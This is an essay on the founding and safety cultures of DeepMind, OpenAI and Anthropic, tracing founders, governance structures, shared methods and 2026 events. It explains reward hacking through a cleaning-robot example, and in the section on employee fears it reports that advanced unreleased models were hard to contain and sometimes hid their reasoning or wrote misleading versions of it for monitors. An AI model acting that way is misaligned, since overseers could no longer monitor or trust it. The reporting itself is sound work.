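Shane Legg was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and, according to TIME, decided there was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He went back to university in 2003 and wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009, at University College London, he met another researcher, Demis Hassabis. The two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can.

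Legg gave his views on risk in a 2011 interview for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quotes him calling AI the "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that anyone could make much progress on AI safety before knowing how the AI would work. He also worried about an arms race if companies or governments began to panic in secret.

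Someone with these views can fear AGI and still try to build it. Shortly before DeepMind's founding, Legg suggested in an online comment that one organization should back several AGI teams and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the organization would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

Hassabis expressed a similar fear to Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, during a visit to SpaceX that R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* dates to 2012 or 2013. Musk described Mars as a refuge if civilization on Earth collapsed, and Hassabis replied that an advanced AI could follow people there. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the technology.

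### The safety board and the bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million and agreed, as a term of the sale, to set up a board to review AI safety and ethics. Hassabis later said the terms also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

The board seems to have done little. R&D World describes a "safety council", presumably the same body, that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had agreed to and that Musk joined. It met once, at SpaceX, and Musk concluded that it was "basically bullshit". He was not neutral, because he had tried to stop the sale by putting together a rival bid. But Google never published the board's membership or any decision it made, so there is little evidence to check his account against.

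DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for more legal independence. They proposed, among other options, a nonprofit-like structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, citing the money it had put into the lab. Fudzilla (2021) reports that Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had by then moved to Google, sat on this board. Executives who answer to Google are poorly placed to restrain it, which is presumably part of why the founders wanted outside control.

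DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence. These changes came long after OpenAI's founding in 2015, when DeepMind's safety board was new and its attempt to gain independence had not yet failed.

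### Who founded OpenAI

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on December 11, 2015, naming a research director, a chief technology officer, seven other founding members and two co-chairs. The announcement gave a previous employer only for Greg Brockman, but Fortune (2015) identified Ilya Sutskever as a former Google research scientist.

| Founder | Role at launch | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
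| Ilya Sutskever | Research director | Google Brain |
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer | Stripe (payments) |
| Trevor Blackwell | Founding member | Y Combinator (start-up accelerator), robotics |
| Vicki Cheung | Founding member | Engineering; last employer not established |
| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member | Stanford University |
| Durk Kingma | Founding member | University of Amsterdam |
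| John Schulman | Founding member | University of California, Berkeley |
| Pamela Vagata | Founding member | Engineering; last employer not established |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Founding member | New York University, Facebook's AI lab |
| Sam Altman | Co-chair | Y Combinator, which he still ran |
| Elon Musk | Co-chair | Tesla and SpaceX, which he still ran |

Klepper's rule for chip makers assigns each firm to the last employer of its first-listed founder, so OpenAI's parent depends on which list of founders one uses. A list that begins with Sutskever makes OpenAI a spinoff of Google Brain, Google's own deep learning group. The announcement's byline puts Brockman before Sutskever, which would make Stripe the parent. R&D World's list of eleven co-founders begins with Altman, which would make it Y Combinator. Neither Stripe nor Y Combinator was an AI lab, so by either of those lists OpenAI would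 count as a de novo firm. A few arbitrary choices have little effect on a study of 91 spinoffs, but for a single firm the choice of list determines the result.

If any founder's employer counts as a parent, OpenAI has at least two in its own industry, Google and Facebook. It also drew founders from several companies in other industries and from four universities. DeepMind qualifies as a parent only if short stays are included. Karpathy was an intern there in 2015, and Schulman listed both DeepMind and Berkeley as affiliations on a paper that year. DeepMind also offered Schulman a job at $250,000 a year, according to an email Brockman sent in 2016.

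Karpathy and Schulman may well have learned technical skills at DeepMind. They are less likely to have picked up how the company was run, because a visiting student sees little of how founders and owners settle questions of control. Phillips did find that junior lawyers copied their old firms more closely than partners did, but the junior lawyers were regular employees, and most had worked at only one firm.

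In 2015, Google owned two separate AI labs, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, which did not merge into Google DeepMind until April 2023. Sutskever worked for Google Brain, but the labs collaborated, and he co-authored DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. He therefore knew some of DeepMind's research at first hand.

Even the link to Google Brain is weaker than the one between Fairchild and Intel. Noyce and Moore thought of Intel themselves while working at Fairchild, whereas Altman proposed the new AI lab to Musk in May 2015, and Musk helped recruit Sutskever to it. On the day of the announcement, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had firmly agreed. There is also no sign that Sutskever left because Google had rejected one of his ideas, which is how many of the spinoffs in Klepper and Thompson's study began.

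Universities may be a more likely source of OpenAI's early way of working than Google. Four of the founding members had come from doctoral research, and OpenAI promised in its founding announcement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. The biotechnology founders in Burton's research also seem to have brought their blueprint from universities. But publishing was also normal at the big companies' AI labs in 2015, so it alone doesn't show where OpenAI's approach came from.

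### Founding a lab against a rival

The announcement mentions neither Google nor DeepMind, but it says that a leading research institution should be able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", which readers could take as a reference to Google. The founders were much more direct in their emails, which came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and in OpenAI's replies to it. Both sides chose emails that helped their case, but the emails were written at the time, so they are better evidence than later recollections.

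In an email exhibit archived by Tech Emails, Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman doubted that anything could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

Competition with Google also influenced decisions about funding and pay. In November 2015 Musk rejected a plan to announce $100 million in funding because it would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and suggested $1 billion. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world.

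Musk gave a simpler explanation at the trial of his lawsuit in April 2026, testifying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favors humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). Accounts differ on when Page said this. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the dispute at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If Page said it then, the remark may have strengthened Musk's commitment, but it can't have prompted Altman's proposal, which was made two months earlier.

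Founders who leave a firm in protest have seen its routines and can decide which to keep. Intel's founders reversed Fairchild's separation of research from manufacturing after watching it fail, but kept other Fairchild practices they had used for years. Most of OpenAI's founders knew DeepMind from outside, mainly through its products, its reputation and what its leaders said. They could reject its ownership by Google, which was public knowledge, but they could not copy how it ran projects or settled arguments.

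Musk is a partial exception, because he had invested in DeepMind and sat on its safety council, so he knew something of its governance without having worked there. In November 2015 Altman told him that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Google had promised DeepMind a review board with a similar role, but OpenAI's board would have no corporate owner above it. Musk's disappointment with the council may have influenced the plan, though Altman did not mention DeepMind when he proposed the rule.

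Both groups of founders objected to control by a single company, and both turned to nonprofit structures. DeepMind's founders made this argument to Google themselves, so the resemblance could have come from two groups facing the same problem rather than from inheritance. At OpenAI, the objection soon extended to its own leaders. In 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, Sutskever reminded him of their shared fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" and argued against giving Musk the chance to become a dictator himself.

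OpenAI's public wording on safety has also changed since the launch. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted the announcement as saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now reads only "as possible". Comparisons of the two labs' early commitments should therefore use launch-day copies.

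### Two papers written across company lines

Researchers at the rival labs were soon working together on safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. They discussed accidents, by which they meant harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend, and used a cleaning robot as their main example. They described five problems:

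1. Side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is the quickest route.
2. Reward hacking. If the robot earns points for seeing no mess, it may cover its camera.
3. Scalable oversight. People can't check every action, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback.
4. Safe exploration. The robot should try new ways to mop but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. Distributional shift. Habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

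The list gave machine learning researchers problems they could study with existing systems, whatever they thought about superintelligence. No DeepMind employee co-wrote it, so it is not evidence of a line of descent from DeepMind to OpenAI. It shows how ideas can move with people who are not founders. Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016, after OpenAI was founded, so anything he brought with him spread through hiring, a form of diffusion.

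OpenAI and DeepMind staff wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" together in 2017. Its authors included Christiano and Amodei, who were both at OpenAI by then, and Legg, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic from DeepMind. The paper addresses the third problem on the 2016 list.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, so somebody has to write a formula for the score. That is difficult for a task such as a backflip, which people can recognize more easily than they can define. The 2017 method learns the score from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the program's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for clips A and B are a and b, it predicts that the person will prefer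 A with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). That is 50 percent if the totals are equal and about 73 percent if A's total is higher by 1. After each batch of choices, the researchers adjust the predictor so that its probabilities fit what people chose. The first program then practices to earn a high predicted score, and people compare new clips.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The comparisons had to continue during training. When the researchers collected them all at the start for the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

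OpenAI and DeepMind both had the method of training models on human preferences from the outset, because their employees developed it together. A later company that trains its models this way could have learned the practice from either lab or from the published paper. The collaboration also shows that competition between the two companies had not divided the small group of people working on safety.

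### An employer or an earlier community?

There is some evidence that DeepMind itself made people worry about AI. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told TIME that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Legg also raised the risks of AGI in job interviews and watched how applicants reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". A company that hires this way may persuade its employees to worry, or it may choose applicants who are already open to the idea. Ibrahim's account suggests that DeepMind persuaded at least some of them.

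But Ibrahim did not go on to found OpenAI. DeepMind's clearest influence on an OpenAI founder was Hassabis's conversation with Musk, who was an investor in DeepMind, not an employee. Google Brain is an even less likely source of the founders' concern about AI. Sutskever worked there, but nothing suggests that he learned to fear AI from his employer, and Google's chief executive, Page, apparently thought such fears misplaced, judging by his reported argument with Musk.

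The evidence for an earlier source is stronger. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had given Legg a $10,000 prize for his research before he co-founded DeepMind. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines for years. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel.

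Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind and put Hassabis in touch with Musk. Thiel and Musk were both later among OpenAI's donors. Hagey reports that Thiel and Altman talked about DeepMind's progress. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, also invested in DeepMind after its first funding round. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* describes him as a former investor director of DeepMind and a co-founder of two organizations concerned with catastrophic risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

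In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. DeepMind's three founders and Musk signed it. In a blog post that February, before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a second post in March, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Amodei, who had not yet joined Google or OpenAI.

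Some of the leading figures at both labs had read the same writers, knew the same funders and expressed concern before OpenAI existed. Their shared concern can therefore be explained without inheritance from DeepMind. Not everyone at OpenAI necessarily shared it, since the evidence is about Altman, Musk and a few researchers, and there is little on what Cheung, Vagata or Blackwell thought. A donation is also weak evidence of belief, because OpenAI's backers included Amazon's cloud business and the Indian technology company Infosys.

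General excitement about AI in the 2010s doesn't explain the concern either. Facebook opened its AI lab in 2013, hired from the same universities and competed for some of the same researchers, including Zaremba. Yet in 2016 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed Musk's fears as "hysterical".

The two labs inherited a shared worry from the earlier community, but no agreed plan. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court exhibits warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could increase the danger, and sent a link to an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog that many people in that community read. Sutskever replied in the essay's terms that if AI could improve very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness might help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI,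 but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

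## What Anthropic took from OpenAI and what it changed

All of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so OpenAI is its parent whichever founder is listed first, whereas OpenAI's own parent depends on that order. Anthropic's founders had also spent years shaping OpenAI, which makes it harder to judge what Anthropic inherited. A practice that both companies share may have started with these founders rather than with OpenAI.

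### The people who left

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Amodei had joined in 2016, helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and set the research direction with Sutskever. Anthropic started in January 2021. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, names seven founders. Some other lists add Ben Mann.

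| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Biophysics, Baidu, Google Brain |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Politics, Stripe |
| Jared Kaplan | Research on scaling | Physics professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling | Theoretical physics |
| Tom Brown | Engineering of GPT-3 | Start-ups, Google Brain |
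| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Google Brain |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Technology journalism |
| Ben Mann (on some lists) | Engineering of GPT-3 | Software engineering |

All of Anthropic's founders except Olah and Daniela Amodei co-wrote the May 2020 paper on GPT-3. OpenAI thus lost several of the people behind its most powerful model to a direct competitor. Phillips found this kind of departure the most dangerous for law firms, but OpenAI survived without obvious damage. Three of the founders had also worked at Google Brain, so Google would count as a secondary parent of Anthropic under Klepper's rule for car makers.

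OpenAI gave a friendly account of the split. It said it expected the new project to focus "less on product development and more on research", and it quoted Amodei telling colleagues that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. Amodei's own accounts are less friendly. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In an interview summarized by The Decoder, he denied any technical quarrel and said he had stopped believing in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima also describes rivalry over power and credit. According to Hagey's reporting, which The Decoder also summarizes, Amodei tried to minimize Greg Brockman's influence over the language models and felt slighted at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. By June 2026 he preferred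 to let the market and the public judge, rather than "drama about why who left what" (Business Today, 2026). As with the chip founders' stories, each side had reason to tell a flattering version.

None of these accounts includes a complaint about building larger models. The disagreement model, extended to many choices, suggests that founders copy whatever they did not dispute. If so, we would expect Anthropic to have kept OpenAI's technical methods and changed how it makes decisions about safety and release.

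### Methods the founders had helped build

The table gives the earliest relevant version of each practice and Anthropic's counterpart.

| Practice | Earliest version | Anthropic's counterpart | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Amodei and others at Baidu, December 2015 (speech); Kaplan, McCandlish and others at OpenAI, January 2020 (language) | In use from the start | Inherited, but largely the founders' own work |
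| Training from human feedback | Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | Bai and others, April 2022 | Inherited, then altered |
| Staged release | Radford, both Amodeis, Clark and others at OpenAI, February 2019 | First Claude model held back, 2022 | Inherited in part |
| Safety documentation | Mitchell and others, mostly at Google, October 2018 | Model card for Claude 2, July 2023 | Probably diffusion |
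| Interpretability | Olah and others at Google, June 2015 | Elhage, Olah and others, December 2021 | Brought from before OpenAI |
| Mission statement | OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | Purpose in its certificate of incorporation | Inherited, minus one promise |
| Control of the company | OpenAI's nonprofit, December 2015 | Public benefit corporation, 2021; Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | New form, similar aim |

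A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and six colleagues published the best-known ones while at OpenAI. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word, and found that it fell smoothly as they added parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. If a model has N parameters and enough data, its loss L is roughly

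L = (c / N)^0.076

where c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by about 0.84, a cut of 16 percent. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, so the formula implies a loss about 30 percent lower. With such a formula, a lab can run cheap experiments on small models, forecast how good a very large one would be, and then decide whether to pay for it.

The founders knew some of this before they joined OpenAI. Amodei had co-written a Baidu paper on speech recognition, which reported that errors fell by about 40 percent for each tenfold increase in training data. But OpenAI paid for the computers and supplied the type of model. Alec Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues, none of whom later founded Anthropic, introduced the first GPT in June 2018. Anthropic's founders learned the design from colleagues at OpenAI and worked out how to enlarge it. OpenAI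 learned their methods for enlarging it and kept using them after they left.

The junior lawyers in Phillips's study probably absorbed rules their firms already had. Amodei's group is closer to Charles Sporck, who helped start Fairchild's overseas assembly before taking the idea to National. When people take a practice they created to a new company, the transfer is weaker evidence of inheritance than usual, because they might have created the practice elsewhere if another employer had given them the means.

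Training from human feedback has a similar history. Brown and Amodei were two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper with DeepMind, and in 2019 they and other OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models. OpenAI described an assistant trained this way in January 2022, and Anthropic described its own in April. Three months is too short for one team to have simply copied the other, so both probably built on their shared work from before the split.

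Anthropic then changed the method with constitutional AI, which it published in December 2022. The model answers a request, criticizes its answer against a written principle and revises it, and researchers train it on the revisions. Next, the model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train a reward predictor, much as people's choices did in 2017. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei presented this as an alternative to human feedback and said that it lets a company show Congress the principles behind its model. In the original version, though, the model took over only the judgments about harm, and people still judged which answers were more helpful.

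### Release and documentation

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, so that its developer can watch for misuse before releasing more. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the larger one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Three of Anthropic's founders were among the announcement's seven authors, so here too they had helped write the policy.

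With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing the model itself. Customers instead sent their text to OpenAI's servers through an API, a connection between programs. OpenAI described this as a way to use its models safely. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models the same way. The arrangement lets a developer block misuse, but it also lets the developer charge for each use, so commercial motives would explain it about as well as caution.

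Amodei told the Council that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. Although Anthropic's founders had complained about how OpenAI decided on releases, OpenAI also held back a trained model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023, the same month that Anthropic released Claude. On this evidence, the companies differed over whether to release a weaker model in the meantime, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022.

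Anthropic's founders probably didn't take much of their approach to safety documentation from OpenAI. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2018 that developers publish a "model card", a short standard document on what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. OpenAI published one for GPT-2 in 2019 and a much longer "system card" with GPT-4. Anthropic published its first such document four months after GPT-4's, when it had been operating for two and a half years and other developers were already publishing them. In September 2023 Anthropic also published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a kind of policy OpenAI didn't have when the founders left.

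### Interpretability and the concern about safety

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In 2015 Olah and two colleagues at Google published dreamlike images that showed what different parts of a network respond to. At OpenAI he led a team that in March 2020 described "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that do an identifiable job, such as detecting a curve. In December 2021 he and others at Anthropic extended the approach to language models.

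Olah had thus pursued one line of research, interpretability, at three employers. OpenAI gave him colleagues and a place to continue, and some of the methods date from his time there, but the research agenda was older. OpenAI also continued to work on interpretability after he left. In 2023 its researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of what GPT-2's neurons do. The difference is one of emphasis, as Anthropic gives interpretability a more prominent place in its public account of itself.

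The concern about safety also predates OpenAI, at least for Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at Google Brain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016 and recalls asking himself whether to work in the field at all. This is a clear case of selection, because a person with these worries had good reason to choose a lab that promised to put humanity's interests first. There is much less evidence from before OpenAI for Brown, McCandlish and Mann, who may have become more worried while working there.

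### Mission statements

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when Amodei and Clark already worked there. In it, OpenAI promised to work for AGI that benefits all of humanity, and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, since advocacy alone would not be enough. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first.

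Anthropic's stated purpose, like OpenAI's, is to benefit humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) quotes the company's aim to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". One can't infer much from this similarity, because few AI companies would name a narrower beneficiary. Anthropic also kept OpenAI's more distinctive argument for being at the cutting edge. Amodei calls his version a "Race to the Top". He argues that if Anthropic succeeds while behaving responsibly, its rivals will have to match its conduct to keep their staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

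He also concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The same tension appears in the Charter, where OpenAI worried about a late race toward AGI that would leave no time for precautions. Anthropic's founders seem to have kept OpenAI's basic justification for building dangerous technology and added an explanation of how one careful company could make others more careful.

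Anthropic dropped OpenAI's promise to stop competing. Under OpenAI's Charter, a rival's progress was supposed to trigger that decision, though OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals deserved help. Amodei instead promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever changed its mind and came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Who controls each company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit, capped how much investors could earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It still had this structure when Anthropic's founders left in 2020. In principle a board with a duty to humanity was in charge, but Amodei complained that a few leaders made the important decisions.

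Anthropic's founders instead set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. But Anthropic later explained that this form only permits directors to consider the public and doesn't make them answer to anyone outside the company. So in 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors.

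Anthropic's Trust predates OpenAI's best-known crisis, so it can't have been a response to it. The Harvard forum published a description of the Trust in October 2023. The next month, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because, as OpenAI announced, he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days OpenAI brought him back under a new board. The founders' distrust of OpenAI's leaders is a more likely influence on the Trust, though none of them mentions a trust in their accounts of leaving.

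The crisis is relevant to how effective such structures are. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not keep him out once employees and investors opposed the decision. No public dispute has tested Anthropic's Trust in the same way.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that directors chosen by the Trust will make up a majority of the board. But the company also gave its seven co-founders a single special share, held through a jointly owned company, that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The founders left OpenAI because they distrusted the few people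 who ran it, yet they have kept most of the shareholder votes at Anthropic for themselves. They would presumably argue that outside investors have less reason than they do to care about safety.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit foundation. Anthropic had already been a public benefit corporation for more than four years, so it did not inherit that legal form from OpenAI. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, or simply chosen a form that Delaware law offers to any company.

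The companies have also converged on products. In 2020, OpenAI expected the new project to differ by doing more research and less product development. But by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

### The training delay of November 2026

Most of this evidence concerns what the companies have written and how they began. The best recent example of how Anthropic acts when caution sets it back is a delay announced in the second "pacing" essay. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in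 new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, the company planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic was now following part of that advice.

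Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the technology is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues while the big training run waits, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The group expects the 14-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, provided Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over more and more research.

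These figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland's group favors an early pause in AI research, which Amodei rejects as infeasible and undesirable. Still, the gap between six weeks and three days is so wide that the delay would look modest even if the figures were far off. Another reason for caution comes from METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

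In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. An outsider can't settle this from the essay. But even if the delay barely changed Anthropic's plans, it publicly commits the company to a standard that it could later fail to meet.

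### What employees at both companies fear

Six days before the essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

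Some employees thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third idea was to keep the strongest models for internal use. Researchers with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said of internal use that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The reply already mentioned a delay to pretraining.

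Mills mostly does not separate what Anthropic's employees said from what OpenAI's said, so readers can't tell from the article which group is more worried or which management listens better. The article is also not a survey, but it counts against the idea that concern about safety left OpenAI with Amodei's group in 2020. Most people now at either company joined after the split, and they work on similar models with similar faults, which may be enough to explain why they share these fears.

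### A distinct safety culture or a family likeness?

The case that Anthropic's culture is distinct rests on decisions in which it gave something up. It held back Claude while ChatGPT was becoming popular, gave outside trustees the power to elect most of its board, delayed a training run, and began letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this sometimes happens, but adds that at other times the company does not do the right thing or has no choice.

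The case that Anthropic resembles OpenAI starts with their founders, who in both cases thought AI might be catastrophic but chose to build it at the frontier anyway, for much the same reason. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example pulls its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better safety practices. In an October reading of the S-1, Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that its central business plan was to have AI improve AI. A month later Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on full self-improvement. By then OpenAI's leaders were also talking about limits, and Altman had called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

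If Amodei's strategy works, the two companies should become more alike, because OpenAI will copy whatever Anthropic does well. A similarity between them in 2026 could therefore reflect Anthropic's influence on OpenAI. People have also kept moving between the companies. For example, Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024.

Anthropic resembles OpenAI most clearly in strategy and technical method, and differs most clearly in how the company is controlled. That is roughly what one would expect if its founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders but not with its plan. On safety practice, the fairest comparison is with OpenAI between 2018 and 2020, when it wrote the Charter and released GPT-2 in stages. Anthropic's founders had helped build that company, and some of what now sets Anthropic apart may be what they kept from it. But OpenAI never gave up safety research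 the way Xerox gave up the lasers that Omnichrome went on making. On the day it announced Amodei's departure, OpenAI described making AI safer as "a company-wide priority".

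## Other companies founded from OpenAI and DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees have founded many companies besides Anthropic, and so have former DeepMind employees. Comparing these companies can help test whether labs inherit their safety culture, which can't be tested with OpenAI and Anthropic alone. If they do inherit it, labs with the same parent should have more similar safety cultures than unrelated labs.

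*DeepMind’s Offspring Proliferate* cites a Business Insider count of nearly 200 former DeepMind employees who had founded or joined start-ups, and TechCrunch's *The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 start-ups by OpenAI alumni. As with Fairchild, the totals depend on what is counted. The search service Keenable, which automatically generates reports from web pages, has answered the same request for a family tree of AI labs at least twice. Its report *Eleven labs trace back to Google DeepMind* lists 27 offspring, and its report *Two founder factories* lists 15.

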